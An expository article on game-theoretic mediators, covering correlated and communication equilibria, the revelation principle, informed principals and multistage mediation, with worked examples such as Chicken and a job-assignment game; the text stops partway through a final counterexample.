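# Mediators, communication equilibria and how to replace a trusted mediator

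## Correlated play and the jobs a mediator does

In game theory, a mediator is a third party that helps players coordinate their choices. It draws a joint plan at random and privately recommends to each player that player's part. In richer settings, it first collects private information from the players. It cannot make anyone obey. The idea grew out of the mathematician Robert Aumann's 1974 work on what economists now call correlated equilibrium, the condition under which obedience is in every player's interest. Players with a mediator can often do better than players who choose independently, but they have to trust it, and economists and cryptographers have spent decades studying what could replace it.

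In the simplest case, a game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The players choose simultaneously, and each cares only about its own expected payoff. A player using a mixed strategy chooses an action at random with fixed probabilities, independently of the other players' choices. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its strategy alone. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies.

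### Chicken without help

Two drivers race toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The row driver's payoff comes first:

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row goes straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

This is the game of Chicken with the payoffs from Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987). It has two Nash equilibria in which neither driver randomizes. In each, one driver swerves and gets 2 while the other goes straight and gets 7, and nothing in the game determines which driver gets the 7.

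The game also has a mixed equilibrium. If the column driver swerves with probability q, the row driver expects 6q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 4q from swerving and 7q from going straight. The row driver is willing to randomise only when these are equal, at q = 2/3. By symmetry, both drivers swerve with probability 2/3, and each expects 14/3, or about 4.67. This equilibrium treats the drivers equally, but they crash in one play out of nine.

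Mutual swerving would give each driver 6, but it is not an equilibrium, since either driver would rather go straight for 7. A public coin can prevent crashes by having row go straight on heads and column on tails, but each driver then averages only 4.5, less than in the mixed equilibrium. After any signal that both drivers see in full, they must play a Nash equilibrium, so the signal can only average over Nash equilibria. Their combined payoff can therefore exceed 28/3 only if the drivers have different information.

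### Drawing a card

Now suppose a mediator draws one of three cards, each with probability 1/3, where each card represents a different outcome other than the crash. The mediator privately tells each driver the action that the card assigns to that driver. A mediator that sends signals but receives nothing is called a correlation device.

Each driver does best to obey if he expects the other to obey. A driver who hears "straight" knows that the other has heard "swerve", so he gets 7 by obeying and 6 by swerving. A driver who hears "swerve" knows that the other is equally likely to go straight or swerve, since two of the three cards tell him to swerve and the other driver's advice differs between them. Obeying gives him an average of ½·6 + ½·2 = 4, and going straight gives him ½·7 + ½·0 = 3.5. When both obey, each averages (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 over the three cards. Aumann pointed out that no average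 of Nash equilibrium payoffs reaches (5, 5).

The general definition asks for exactly this check. Let p be the probability distribution from which the mediator draws. It is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player, every action a that the mediator might recommend and every alternative b,

Σ p(a, s) · [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] ≥ 0,

where s runs over the combinations of actions the other players may take and u is the player's own payoff. These inequalities are the obedience constraints. They are linear in the probabilities, so a computer can find the best correlated equilibrium of a game by linear programming, whereas a Nash equilibrium is a fixed point and in general much harder to find. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies them too, with the players' actions independent of one another. As *On Unconditionally Secure Multiparty Computation for Realizing Correlated Equilibria in Games* (2013) notes,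 players can reach those equilibria by choosing independently, and it is only the remaining ones that seem to call for a mediator.

In Chicken, swerving is worthwhile for a driver who thinks the other will go straight with probability at least 1/3. With three equally likely cards, a driver told to swerve puts that probability at 1/2, so the mediator can draw mutual swerving more often and still be obeyed. It can draw that outcome with probability 1/2 and each of the two one-sided outcomes with probability 1/4. *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2020) uses the same probabilities. A driver told to swerve now thinks the other will go straight with probability exactly 1/3. Obeying and disobeying both yield 14/3, so the driver has no reason to disobey. A driver told to go straight still gets 7 by obeying and 6 by swerving.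 Each driver averages ½·6 + ¼·2 + ¼·7 = 21/4, or 5.25.

No device, symmetric or not, gives the pair a higher expected total. Write m for the probability that both swerve, r for the probability that only row goes straight and c for the probability that only column does. Row obeys "swerve" only if 6m + 2c ≥ 7m, or m ≤ 2c. Column's constraint is m ≤ 2r. Adding the two gives m ≤ r + c, so m is at most 1/2. Mutual swerving pays the pair 12 and every other outcome pays them at most 9, so their expected total is at most 10.5. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gets the same maximum from a linear program.

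With this best device, however, disobedience becomes profitable if a driver has even the slightest suspicion that the other will ignore the advice "straight" and swerve. Laboratory evidence makes that suspicion plausible. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, review several tests, including a Chicken experiment by Duffy and Feltovich in which subjects followed about 75% of the recommendations that came from a correlated equilibrium and 53% of those that did not. Subjects can evidently tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they still ignored a quarter of the good advice. Forges and Ray caution that the reasons are hard to separate, because a subject may misjudge the conditional probabilities or doubt that the partner is rational. A designer who expects such players would do well to give up the last quarter of a point and use the three equal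 cards.

A mediator cannot always help. Aumann's example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, so neither will follow advice to cooperate, whatever distribution the mediator draws it from.

Aumann's formal model has no mediator. He proved that if the players start from the same prior beliefs, and it is common knowledge that each maximises its expected payoff given what it knows, then their play follows a correlated equilibrium. The players' differing information takes the place of the mediator's draw. This is a good reason to take correlated equilibrium seriously even where there is no mediator, but it doesn't help two drivers who would like an expected payoff of 5.25 each and have no suitable private signals.

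### When a driver sees the whole card

Suppose the row driver can see the whole card in the example with three equally likely cards. When the card tells both drivers to swerve, row knows that column will swerve, and goes straight to get 7. Row's average payoff rises from 5 to (7 + 7 + 2)/3 = 16/3, and column's falls to (2 + 2 + 7)/3 = 11/3. Even if column knows that row is peeking, it can't gain by ignoring the advice to swerve, because row will certainly go straight, and swerving then gives column 2 rather than 0. The leak therefore turns a fair device into a lottery over the two lopsided Nash equilibria, with the one that favors row twice as likely as the other.

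If both drivers see the card, one that tells both to swerve won't work, because each would want to drive straight while the other swerves. The drivers can then only average over Nash equilibria. In *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk*, Vida and Forges (2011) explain that two players with no private information cannot replace a mediator with plain conversation because both know every message that has passed between them. Money may be able to substitute for secrecy. *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts* describes a protocol in which both players see the full draw after each has deposited collateral.

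### The separate jobs

The card dealer in Chicken does several things at once, and a substitute may manage some of them and not others.

The mediator draws at random, and no player may influence the draw. Otherwise, each player in Chicken would push for the card that tells them to go straight. Dodis and Rabin, in *Cryptography and Game Theory*, likewise require that any procedure replacing a trusted party have the players generate the randomness jointly, with none of them in control of it. Joint randomness is the easy part on its own. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, observe that a common coin flip is the special case in which both players receive the same result, so there is nothing to hide.

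The mediator also delivers each part privately, and the peeking driver defeats that privacy. The signals need not name actions. In Aumann's 1974 device, as Forges and Ray recount it, chance picks A, B or C with equal probability, one player learns only whether it was A, and the other learns only whether it was C. If the row player goes straight on A and the column player goes straight on C, the result is the same as in the three-card draw. Any device with signals of this kind has an equivalent that recommends actions directly.

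In other games, a mediator also collects private reports from the players. Chicken doesn't require this because both drivers know all the payoffs. But if one of them might be driving a truck that would survive a crash, the mediator would want to know before randomly choosing its recommendations, and every driver would have a motive to claim to be driving a truck. The rule that turns reports into recommendations must then give players an incentive both to report honestly and to follow the recommendations. Such a rule is a communication equilibrium. It also requires more trust in the mediator. Vida and Forges stress that this kind of mediator learns everything the players know, while a correlation device receives none of that information.

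Finally, the mediator releases everything at the same moment. Suppose the drivers instead work out the draw between themselves, and row learns its part first. If that part is "swerve", row's expected payoff falls from 5 to 4. If row can break off at that point, and the drivers then fall back on the mixed equilibrium, row expects 14/3 instead. So row breaks off at every "swerve" and carries on at every "straight", which raises its average to 49/9, about 5.4, and leaves column with 34/9, about 3.8. The drivers' procedure lacks what cryptographers call fairness, which means that if one party learns its result, all of them do. *Completely Fair SFE and Coalition-Safe Cheap Talk*, by Lepinski, Micali and colleagues, describes a completely fair protocol as one in which the players learn their results "atomically", in a single indivisible step.

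None of the jobs above lets the mediator choose actions for the players. Forges and Ray show what this power can add, using a game from Moulin and Vial whose only correlated equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 3. If the players can commit in advance to whatever actions a device selects, each gets 4, and neither prefers to stay out while the other is committed. This would fail if the device only recommended the actions, because a player who heard its recommendation would want to do something else.

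### Talk, types and threats

Four notions come up whenever somebody tries to do without the mediator.

Cheap talk is communication that doesn't bind the players or change the payoffs. In Garrido-Merchán's smallest example, one player sees whether the world is in state A or B, each equally likely, and another must guess the state. Both receive a payoff of 1 if the guess is correct. Each player's expected payoff is 0.5 without communication and 1 if the first player honestly names the state. Theorists usually assume that players talk before they act. In *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007), for instance, all players know when the talking ends and then act simultaneously.

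A player's type is what it privately knows when the game begins. For example, a firm deciding whether to enter a market knows whether it is strong or weak, while the incumbent firm knows only that 60% of such entrants are strong.

A punishment strategy leaves a detected deviator worse off than the intended equilibrium would. In Chicken, if row breaks off the draw, column can respond by going straight. Row's best reply is then to swerve, which gives it 2. This is less than the 4 it expected from following its unwelcome advice, so row no longer wants to break off.

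Sequential rationality rules out empty threats by requiring that each player's plan remain the best one for that player after every history, including histories that would not occur if everyone followed their plans. If the established firm in Garrido-Merchán's entry game threatened to fight every entrant, weak firms would believe it and stay out, so any firm that did enter would be strong. Against a strong firm, fighting earns −1 and accommodation earns 1, so the established firm would not carry out its threat. Column's threat in Chicken passes the test, because going straight against a driver who swerves is a Nash equilibrium. *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* (Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen, 2013) shows that not every game has a threat that passes.

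### Nobody to trust

Dodis, Halevi and Rabin note that a mediator can achieve anything two players achieve in equilibrium by talking and then playing, since it could simulate the whole conversation and tell each player only which action to take. In games without private information, talking therefore cannot produce any equilibrium outcome that is not also a correlated equilibrium outcome. It is harder to say when players can achieve everything a mediator can without having to trust anyone.

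Whether players can achieve everything a mediator can by talk alone is the harder question, and the answer depends heavily on the number of players and on how credible their threats have to be. Laclau, Vida and Āzacis (2024), in *Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information*, prove that four players with no private information can reach essentially every correlated equilibrium by talk alone, without empty threats. Two drivers in a game of Chicken can reach nothing better than an average of Nash equilibria through plain talk, because they have no third party to carry a secret between them.

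## Mediators that collect private information: communication equilibrium and its rivals

A diplomat who shuttles between two governments has to ask each what it would accept, and an employment agency has to ask applicants what they are good at. The economist Roger Myerson worked out the general theory of such mediators in 1982. In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), Myerson explains that getting people to report honestly is the problem of adverse selection, and getting them to obey the mediator is the problem of moral hazard.

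### Report, draw, recommend

Each player i has a type tᵢ. Nature draws the combination of types, t, from a probability distribution p that all the players know, and each player sees only its own type. The mediator then works as follows.

1. Each player privately reports a type, true or false.
2. The mediator draws a combination of actions a with probability μ(a|t), where t is now the combination of reported types.
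3. It privately tells each player that player's own part of a.
4. The players choose their actions. Payoffs depend on those actions and on the true types.

The players know the rule μ in advance. It is a communication equilibrium if no player can gain by deceiving the mediator in any way while the others are honest and obedient. A deceiver's plan has two parts: a report rᵢ, and a function δ that turns every recommendation the player might hear into the action it will really take. Write t₋ᵢ for the types of everyone except i, and a₋ᵢ for their actions. The condition is

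Σ p(t₋ᵢ|tᵢ) μ(a|tᵢ, t₋ᵢ) uᵢ(a, t) ≥ Σ p(t₋ᵢ|tᵢ) μ(a|rᵢ, t₋ᵢ) uᵢ(δ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ, t)

for every player i, true type tᵢ, report rᵢ and function δ, where both sums run over t₋ᵢ and a. If every player has only one type, there is nothing to lie about, and the obedience constraints of correlated equilibrium are all that remain.

A rule can pass separate checks for honesty and obedience and still fail. Suppose the row player in Chicken is equally likely to be a driver or a gambler at the roadside. The gambler calls "swerve" or "straight" and wins 1 for naming column's move. Column can't tell which it faces, and its payoff against a gambler is fixed. If row reports being a driver, the mediator draws one of the three equally likely cards. If row reports being a gambler, the mediator draws column's move with the same odds and tells row that move.

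An honest and obedient driver averages 5, and an honest driver can't gain by disobeying. A driver who claims to be a gambler and then obeys makes the same move as column, for an average of (6 + 6 + 0)/3 = 4. Neither lying nor disobeying alone raises the driver's average, but a driver who claims to be a gambler, hears column's move and does the opposite averages (7 + 7 + 2)/3 = 16/3.

The mediator can repair the scheme by making the gambler's tip less reliable. When column is going to go straight, the mediator tells the gambler so only half the time and otherwise says "swerve". A lying driver now does best to go straight on hearing "swerve" and to swerve on hearing "straight", which yields 14/3 + 1/3 = 5, no more than honesty. The gambler then wins five times in six instead of always.

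Like those of correlated equilibrium, these constraints are linear in the probabilities, so a mediator that secretly tosses a coin to choose between two communication equilibria also implements a communication equilibrium. With finitely many types and actions, finding the best rule for any weighted sum of expected payoffs is again a linear programme, as Gan, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *Optimal Coordination in Generalized Principal-Agent Problems*. A player with two types and four actions has 2 × 4⁴ = 512 plans for each true type, or 1,024 in all, but the programme doesn't need a separate constraint for each plan. A deceiver can pick its best response to each recommendation separately, so sixteen auxiliary variables and 68 inequalities are enough. The harder requirement in practice is that whoever writes the programme must know the prior and everyone's payoffs.

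### The revelation principle

A canonical mediator, which asks players only for their types and recommends only actions, can produce any outcome that any communication system produces in a Nash equilibrium. Real institutions usually have more structure, such as haggling, several rounds of messages and committees, but this can't achieve anything more in equilibrium. Several economists independently found versions of this result, the revelation principle, in the 1970s. Forges, Koessler and Salamanca (2024), in *Interacting mechanisms*, credit Myerson's 1982 paper with the general version, which covers private information and private actions together. Françoise Forges and Myerson extended it in 1986.

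The proof is the simulation that Dodis, Halevi and Rabin describe for plain conversation, with types added. In any equilibrium of the game played with any system, each type of each player has a rule for what to send and a rule for how to act on the replies. The canonical mediator collects the types, works out the messages those types would have sent, feeds them through the system, and recommends to each player the action they would have taken on receiving the replies. If everybody is honest and obedient, the same types lead to the same actions with the same probabilities as in the original equilibrium.

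Suppose that a player of type tᵢ reports rᵢ and then applies some δ to the advice. In the original system, this player could have got the same payoff by sending the messages that type rᵢ sends, working out what type rᵢ would do with the replies, and applying δ to that. Because the original strategies formed an equilibrium, this deviation can't have improved the payoff. As Myerson explains it, a player who lies to this mediator only gives false input to its own strategy. The converse needs no proof, since a canonical mediator is itself a communication system.

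The argument requires a mediator that can carry out the simulation, commit to the rule and keep every report secret. Any type must be free to send any message, so the theorem doesn't cover hard evidence such as a medical record. The players must also have no other way to communicate. The principle doesn't make honesty the only equilibrium, because if all the others ignore the mediator, a player may as well ignore it too.

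The principle also concerns Nash equilibrium. Forges and colleagues note that it can fail for perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which also requires sequential rationality and sensible beliefs, even after unexpected events. For the one-shot mediator, they show that it holds when every combination of types has positive probability. The problem is more serious when the game has several stages.

### A mediator that garbles what it hears

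Forges, in *Fifty six years of cheap talk*, gives an example with one informed player. A worker is creative or administrative with equal probability and knows which. An employer has to assign the worker to one of four posts, each either administrative or creative and either local or in some exotic place. The employer wants a post that fits. The worker wants a challenge, though not too great a one. The worker's payoff comes first:

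| | Administrative, local | Administrative, exotic | Creative, exotic | Creative, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Creative worker** | 7, 0 | 1, 3 | 6, 4 | 3, 5 |
| **Administrative worker** | 3, 5 | 5, 4 | 0, 3 | 9, 0 |

An employer who learns nothing expects 3.5 from either exotic post and 2.5 from either local one. It picks an exotic post, and the worker gets 3 on average. An employer who knew the worker's type would assign the local post that fits, which gives each type a payoff of 3. But then a creative worker could get 7 by claiming to be administrative, and an administrative worker could get 9 by claiming to be creative. Both would lie, so a mediator that only passes on the worker's report would not receive truthful reports.

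Suppose instead that the mediator recommends only exotic posts, choosing the one that fits the reported type with probability x and the other with probability 1 − x. A creative worker gets 6x + (1 − x) from honesty and x + 6(1 − x) from lying, so honesty is optimal whenever x is at least 1/2. The same holds for an administrative worker. An employer who hears "creative, exotic" believes with probability x that the worker is creative. Obeying gives the employer 4x + 3(1 − x) = 3 + x, and switching to the local creative post gives 5x, so the employer obeys only if x is at most 3/4.

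Forges's mediator sets x = 3/4. A creative worker then gets 4.75 from honesty and 2.25 from lying, while an administrative worker gets 3.75 from honesty and 1.25 from lying. The worker averages 4.25 and the employer 3.75, so both do better than without the mediator. Honesty is safe for the worker only because the noise in the advice keeps the employer from being sure what the worker reported. If the advice were more accurate, the employer would be confident enough to override it and assign the dull local post, and the worker, foreseeing this, would lie.

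No mediator can give the worker an average payoff above 4.25, even one that could read the worker's type directly. Forges also shows that in this example the worker could reach the same payoffs by talking to the employer without a mediator. Each type would then have to choose at random between two messages, in exactly the right proportions, while being indifferent between them. Using the mediator seems more robust to me, because each type strictly prefers to tell the truth.

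In other settings, the mediator must let some mutually beneficial trades fail in order to get honest reports. In Myerson's trading example, a seller values an object at $0 or $80 and a buyer values it at $100 or $20, each with equal probability. Trade benefits both unless the seller's value is $80 and the buyer's is $20. Suppose the mediator always recommends a price halfway between the two reported values. A seller whose true value is $0 then expects a profit of $30 from reporting honestly and $45 from claiming $80.

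Myerson's remedy changes the prices and adds a risk that no trade happens. If both are eager, they trade at 50. If only one is, they trade with probability 5/6, at 80 when the seller is reluctant and at 20 when the buyer is. An eager seller now expects 33.33 whether lying or telling the truth. As a result of the added risk, one meeting in twelve ends without a trade that would have benefited both sides. No plan that treats buyer and seller alike can make trade more likely. The plan also depends on separate reports. An eager seller who learned before reporting that the buyer was eager could expect (5/6) × 80, or about 67, by claiming to be reluctant, against 50 for telling the truth.

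### Five ways to extend correlated equilibrium

Communication equilibrium is one of several ways to extend Aumann's correlated equilibrium to games with private information. Forges's *Five Legitimate Definitions of Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information* (1993) showed that the definitions then in use are not equivalent. They differ in what the mediator knows and in how much of its plan a player hears. Forges re-examined some of them in *Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information Revisited* (2006) because of a mistake in the earlier paper.

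| Definition | What the mediator knows about types | What a player hears |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic-form correlated equilibrium | Nothing | An action for every type it might have had |
| Agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium | Nothing when it draws the plan | Only the action for its true type |
| Communication equilibrium | What the players report | An action, which may reflect others' reports |
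| Bayesian solution | Every player's type | An action, which may reflect others' types |
| Bayes correlated equilibrium | Every type, and facts that no player knows | An action, which may reflect all of this |

In the first two, the mediator's draw is independent of the players' types, so a player can't learn anything about anyone else's type from the advice. The agent-normal-form version treats each type of a player as a separate person. It is as if the player received a sealed envelope for each of its possible types and could open only the one for its true type. Something outside the mediator has to enforce this restriction.

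The last two definitions drop the honesty constraint and keep only obedience. If a mediator's messages reflect outside events that also affect the players' types, the mediator might know those types without asking. *Implementability of Correlated and Communication Equilibrium Outcomes in Incomplete Information Games* (2009) considers this possibility alongside direct reporting. The fifth definition comes from Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris.

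Every strategic-form correlated equilibrium outcome is also an outcome under the other four concepts, because a player who hears less of the plan has fewer ways to exploit it. The set of agent-normal-form equilibria and the set of communication equilibria both lie inside the set of Bayesian solutions, which lies inside the set of Bayes correlated equilibria. Neither of the first two sets contains the other.

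The job game separates most of these definitions. A mediator that knows nothing about the worker can't help the employer, so the first two definitions allow only the payoffs (3, 3.5). Communication equilibrium allows (4.25, 3.75). A Bayesian solution also allows (3, 5), which results when the mediator recommends the local post that fits. The employer willingly obeys, and the worker has no chance to lie.

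Chicken with a gambler separates the definitions in the other direction. If the gambler's perfect tip is in an envelope that a driver can't open, the driver and column play the three cards and the gambler always wins. This is an agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium. It isn't a communication equilibrium, because the driver would claim to be a gambler to get the tip, and it isn't a strategic-form correlated equilibrium, because under that definition the driver hears the tip too. A game in which a single player guesses the result of an unseen coin toss separates the last two definitions, because a mediator who knows the result can make every guess correct but one who knows only the players' types can't help.

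The right definition depends on the purpose. In Forges's 1993 view, the agent-normal-form version was the one that extends Aumann's theorem about rational players with a common prior. Bayes correlated equilibrium is most useful to an outsider who doesn't know what the players know. Makris and Renou (2021), in *Information Design in Multi-Stage Games*, give the example of an analyst studying a central bank's auctions of short-term funds, who knows the auction rules but not the banks' private information. The Bayes correlated equilibria are then all the outcomes that could arise in equilibrium under some extra information for the banks. No mediator need exist, so Forges and Ray call this one metaphoric. Communication equilibrium is the relevant standard for somebody who means to build a mediator, because it alone requires that players have an incentive to report their private information truthfully.

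### When an interested party picks the mediator

So far we have taken the rule μ as given, but someone has to choose it, and whoever does may have a stake in the result. Bayesian persuasion allows the designer a stake but assumes they have no private knowledge when they choose the rule. Forges (2019) explains in *Games with incomplete information* that the designer commits to a reliable experiment before learning the state of the world, and so faces no honesty constraint. But a platform operator or a diplomat often knows something relevant before setting up the channel.

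Koessler and Skreta (2026, forthcoming in *Theoretical Economics*) study that case in *Informed communication equilibrium*. One player, the principal, learns its type and then publicly chooses any communication device. All players, including the principal, report to the device, receive private messages and act. They cannot communicate outside it. The usual approach would pick the communication equilibrium that maximizes the principal's average payoff across its types. But a type that does badly in that equilibrium may prefer another device, and the other players may infer something about the principal's type from the switch.

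Koessler and Skreta find a condition for which communication equilibria survive. A device survives if, for some belief the other players could hold about the principal's type, the game without communication has a Nash equilibrium that gives no type of the principal more than the device does. The condition is necessary because the principal can always choose to have no communication. It is sufficient because the players can respond to any unexpected device by ignoring its messages and playing that equilibrium. They can do this only because the device just gives advice, and they couldn't ignore a binding decision or verified evidence in the same way.

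The noisy mediator in the job game passes this test. Suppose the worker chooses the mediator after learning its own type. If the worker picks an unexpected mediator, the employer can ignore it, still believe that the two types are equally likely, and toss a coin between the exotic posts. A creative worker then gets 3.5 instead of 4.75, and an administrative worker gets 2.5 instead of 3.75, so neither type wants to switch.

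Koessler and Skreta also construct a game in which the device that is best on average fails. A principal promotes a technology to three agents. The principal is type 1 with probability 3/4 and type 2 otherwise. Type 1 earns 3 if the first agent adopts and nothing otherwise. Type 2 earns 1 if the first agent does not adopt and nothing otherwise. But if the second agent adopts and the third doesn't, either type takes a loss instead of the profit it would have made. Agents who have the same belief about the principal never produce that combination, but a device that advises them privately can produce it and use the loss to punish lies.

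If the principal reports type 1, the best device on average advises all three agents to adopt with probability 1/3, and with probability 2/3 it advises only the second to adopt. If the principal reports type 2, it advises the first two to adopt. Type 1 gets 1 and type 2 gets 0, for an average of 3/4. Either type would risk the loss by lying.

In the silent game, the principal's payoffs depend only on how likely the first agent is to adopt. Type 1 gets 1 or less only if that probability is at most 1/3, and then type 2 gets at least 2/3, compared with 0 under the device. So whatever the agents believe, at least one type prefers silence, and the device fails the test. The only payoffs that pass are those from silence, 0 for type 1 and 1 for type 2, which lower the principal's average payoff from 3/4 to 1/4.

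The problem can arise without private information. In another of their examples, which has none, the principal's payoff is 4 in the only Nash equilibrium and 3 in a correlated equilibrium, so a principal who controls the device would switch it off.

In some broad classes of games, the principal's choice does no damage. Every communication equilibrium passes if some outcome is the worst possible for every type of the principal and the other players can credibly bring it about under some belief. Peace negotiations are often like this, with war as the worst outcome. Every communication equilibrium also passes in a sender-receiver game, such as the job game, if the sender's payoff doesn't depend on its type. In any game, an outcome passes if the principal could reach it by speaking publicly to the others, with no mediator. The devices at risk are those that need private advice and leave some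 type of the principal worse off than silence would.

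## Mediation in games with several stages

A mediator that advises on a long negotiation or a series of auctions has to keep collecting information during play, because at each stage the players learn new things and take actions that the others may not see. Myerson (1986), in *Multistage Games with Communication*, and Forges, in a paper of the same year, worked out how such a mediator operates.

### News in, one action out

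Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, set out the timing of each stage as follows.

1. Nature draws new signals, with odds that may depend on everything that has happened so far. Each player sees only its own signal.
2. Each player privately reports that signal, along with the action it took at the previous stage.
3. The mediator privately recommends one action to each player, using all the reports and recommendations up to that point.
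4. The players act.

Communication equilibrium is defined as in a one-shot game, except that a player who deviates can plan lies and disobedience across all the stages. Forges showed that the simulation argument for the revelation principle also carries over, as long as the solution concept is Nash equilibrium.

This mediator never reveals more than the next action. It could instead hand each player a complete plan at the start, but an example of Myerson's, which Forges and Ray retell, shows what that would cost. Player 1 can stay out, which gives both players 3, or go in. If it goes in, the two play this game:

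| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the mediator tosses a fair coin to choose between the two outcomes with positive payoffs. If it announces the result after player 1 has gone in, both players follow it, because each outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the second stage. Each player then expects 4.5, so player 1 prefers going in to the 3 it gets by staying out. If the mediator announces the result beforehand, player 1 goes in only when the result is the outcome it prefers. Player 1 then expects 5 and player 2 expects 2.5. If the mediator gives all its advice before player 1 decides whether to go in, player 2 cannot expect more than 3, because player 1 will never go in to play Top.

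In general, a player's incentive to obey, given what it knows, is an average over what it doesn't know. A player that would obey whatever it learned will therefore also obey without learning it, but the converse fails. Player 1 obeys when the coin is hidden because ½·7 + ½·2 = 4.5 is more than 3. If it sees the coin, it disobeys whenever obeying would yield 2 instead of 3.

The coin needs no reports. Forges and Ray use the term "autonomous" for a device that only sends signals as the game goes on. *Communication Equilibria in Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* defines a range of devices between autonomous ones and those that take reports at every stage. These devices take reports from the players before each of the first r stages and keep sending signals afterwards. In the repeated games the paper covers, several of them give the same equilibrium payoffs, so taking reports for more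 stages doesn't always make a difference.

### Advice that nobody expects to hear

Nash equilibrium doesn't require sequential rationality, so a mediator's rule can rest on an empty threat, in the form of advice that nobody would hear if everyone were honest. Gerardi and Myerson (2005), in *Sequential Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Communication*, give an example with a decision-maker who chooses a, b or c and an informant who has no action to take. The decision-maker's type is red or blue, and the informant's is high or low. Blue and low never occur together, and the other three combinations are equally likely. The decision-maker's payoff comes first:

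| | Red, high | Red, low | Blue, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| **b** | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **c** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

The mediator recommends the decision-maker's favorite action in each column: a, c and b. If it hears the impossible combination of blue and low, it recommends a.

A low informant gets 1 from honesty and 0 from lying. A high informant gets 0 or 1 from honesty, depending on the decision-maker's type, for an average of ½. If it claims to be low, it gets 2 from a red decision-maker and −1 from a blue one, which also averages ½. Nobody gains by lying, so this is a communication equilibrium. But a blue decision-maker knows that the informant is high. If it hears "a", playing a would give it −1 and playing b would give it 1, so it will play b. A high informant who lies therefore gets 3/2 on average, more than the ½ from honesty. Gerardi and Myerson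 show that if the decision-maker must act rationally after every message, no communication system can achieve anything in this game that the players couldn't achieve without communicating.

### Codominated actions

To rule out threats like this, a theory has to specify what players believe after a surprise. Myerson used conditional probability systems, which assign probabilities given every possible event, even one with probability zero. One can construct such a system by giving everything at least a tiny probability, applying Bayes's rule, and letting the tiny probabilities shrink to zero. A sequential communication equilibrium is a communication equilibrium together with such a system, under which honesty and obedience remain best after every history for any player who has been honest so far. The mediator may also make mistakes, so a player who hears strange advice can attribute it to the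 mediator's error instead of other players' lies.

Checking every conceivable belief would be hopeless, but Myerson found a shortcut. Take a one-shot game first, and let B be a collection that contains, for each player i and type tᵢ, a set of actions Bᵢ(tᵢ), some of which may be empty. Suppose the mediator draws types and recommendations from some distribution π that gives positive probability to at least one recommendation in B. Everybody who hears such a recommendation is willing to follow it if

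Σ π(t, a) · [uᵢ(a, t) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ, t)] ≥ 0

for every player i, type tᵢ, action aᵢ in Bᵢ(tᵢ) and alternative bᵢ, where the sum runs over the other players' types and actions. If no such π exists, the actions in B are codominated. In a game with several stages, one starts from the last stage and works backward. Each player's private history takes the place of its type, and players presume that nobody will take a codominated action later on.

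A dominated action is always codominated, but other actions can be as well. Suppose a newcomer can stay out of a market, which gives it 0 and the incumbent 5, or enter, after which the two firms choose simultaneously:

| | Incumbent fights | Incumbent accommodates |
|---|---|---|
| **Newcomer expands** | −1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Newcomer stays small** | −2, 3 | 1, 2 |

A mediator advises the newcomer to stay out. If the newcomer enters anyway, the mediator advises it to stay small and the incumbent to fight. Entering then gives the newcomer at most −1, so it stays out, and this is a communication equilibrium.

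Expanding dominates staying small, so the newcomer will disobey any recommendation to stay small. Fighting isn't dominated, because it is the incumbent's best reply to a newcomer that stays small. But if the mediator never recommends staying small, an incumbent told to fight knows the newcomer will expand, and will disobey. Staying small and fighting are therefore codominated. Once both are removed, the newcomer expects 3 from entering, and in the only sequential communication equilibrium it enters, expands and meets no resistance.

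Myerson proved that a communication equilibrium is sequential if and only if it never uses codominated actions. An analyst can therefore delete these actions and compute the communication equilibria of the remaining game, which again means solving linear inequalities and doesn't require calculating beliefs.

### Where the revelation principle fails

Economists studying mechanisms with several periods have often cited Myerson's paper and then considered only mediators that ask players for new information and recommend actions. But Myerson's equilibrium concept is slightly weaker than the standard one, sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson defined in 1982. Their definition requires each player's mistakes at each point in the game to be independent of everyone else's. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that the revelation principle fails under this stricter requirement.

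Their counterexample has two players and a mediator that also takes an action.

- In period 1, player 1 chooses A, B or C.
- In period 2, player 1 privately sees a signal, n or p, with equal probability. The mediator then chooses A or B.
- In period 3, the mediator and player 2 see whether the mediator's choice differs from player 1's, as it always does after C. Player 2 then decides whether to punish.

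Player 1 gains 1 if the choices differ, loses 1 if player 2 punishes, and loses 3 for choosing C. Player 2 loses 1 for punishing, unless player 1 chose C and saw p.

In the intended outcome, the mediator recommends A or B on the toss of a fair coin, player 1 obeys, the mediator makes the same choice, and player 2 does not punish. Player 1 then gets 0 but could get 1 by disobeying, so it will obey only if punishment is certain to follow a mismatch. Player 2 will punish only if it is certain that player 1 chose C and saw p.

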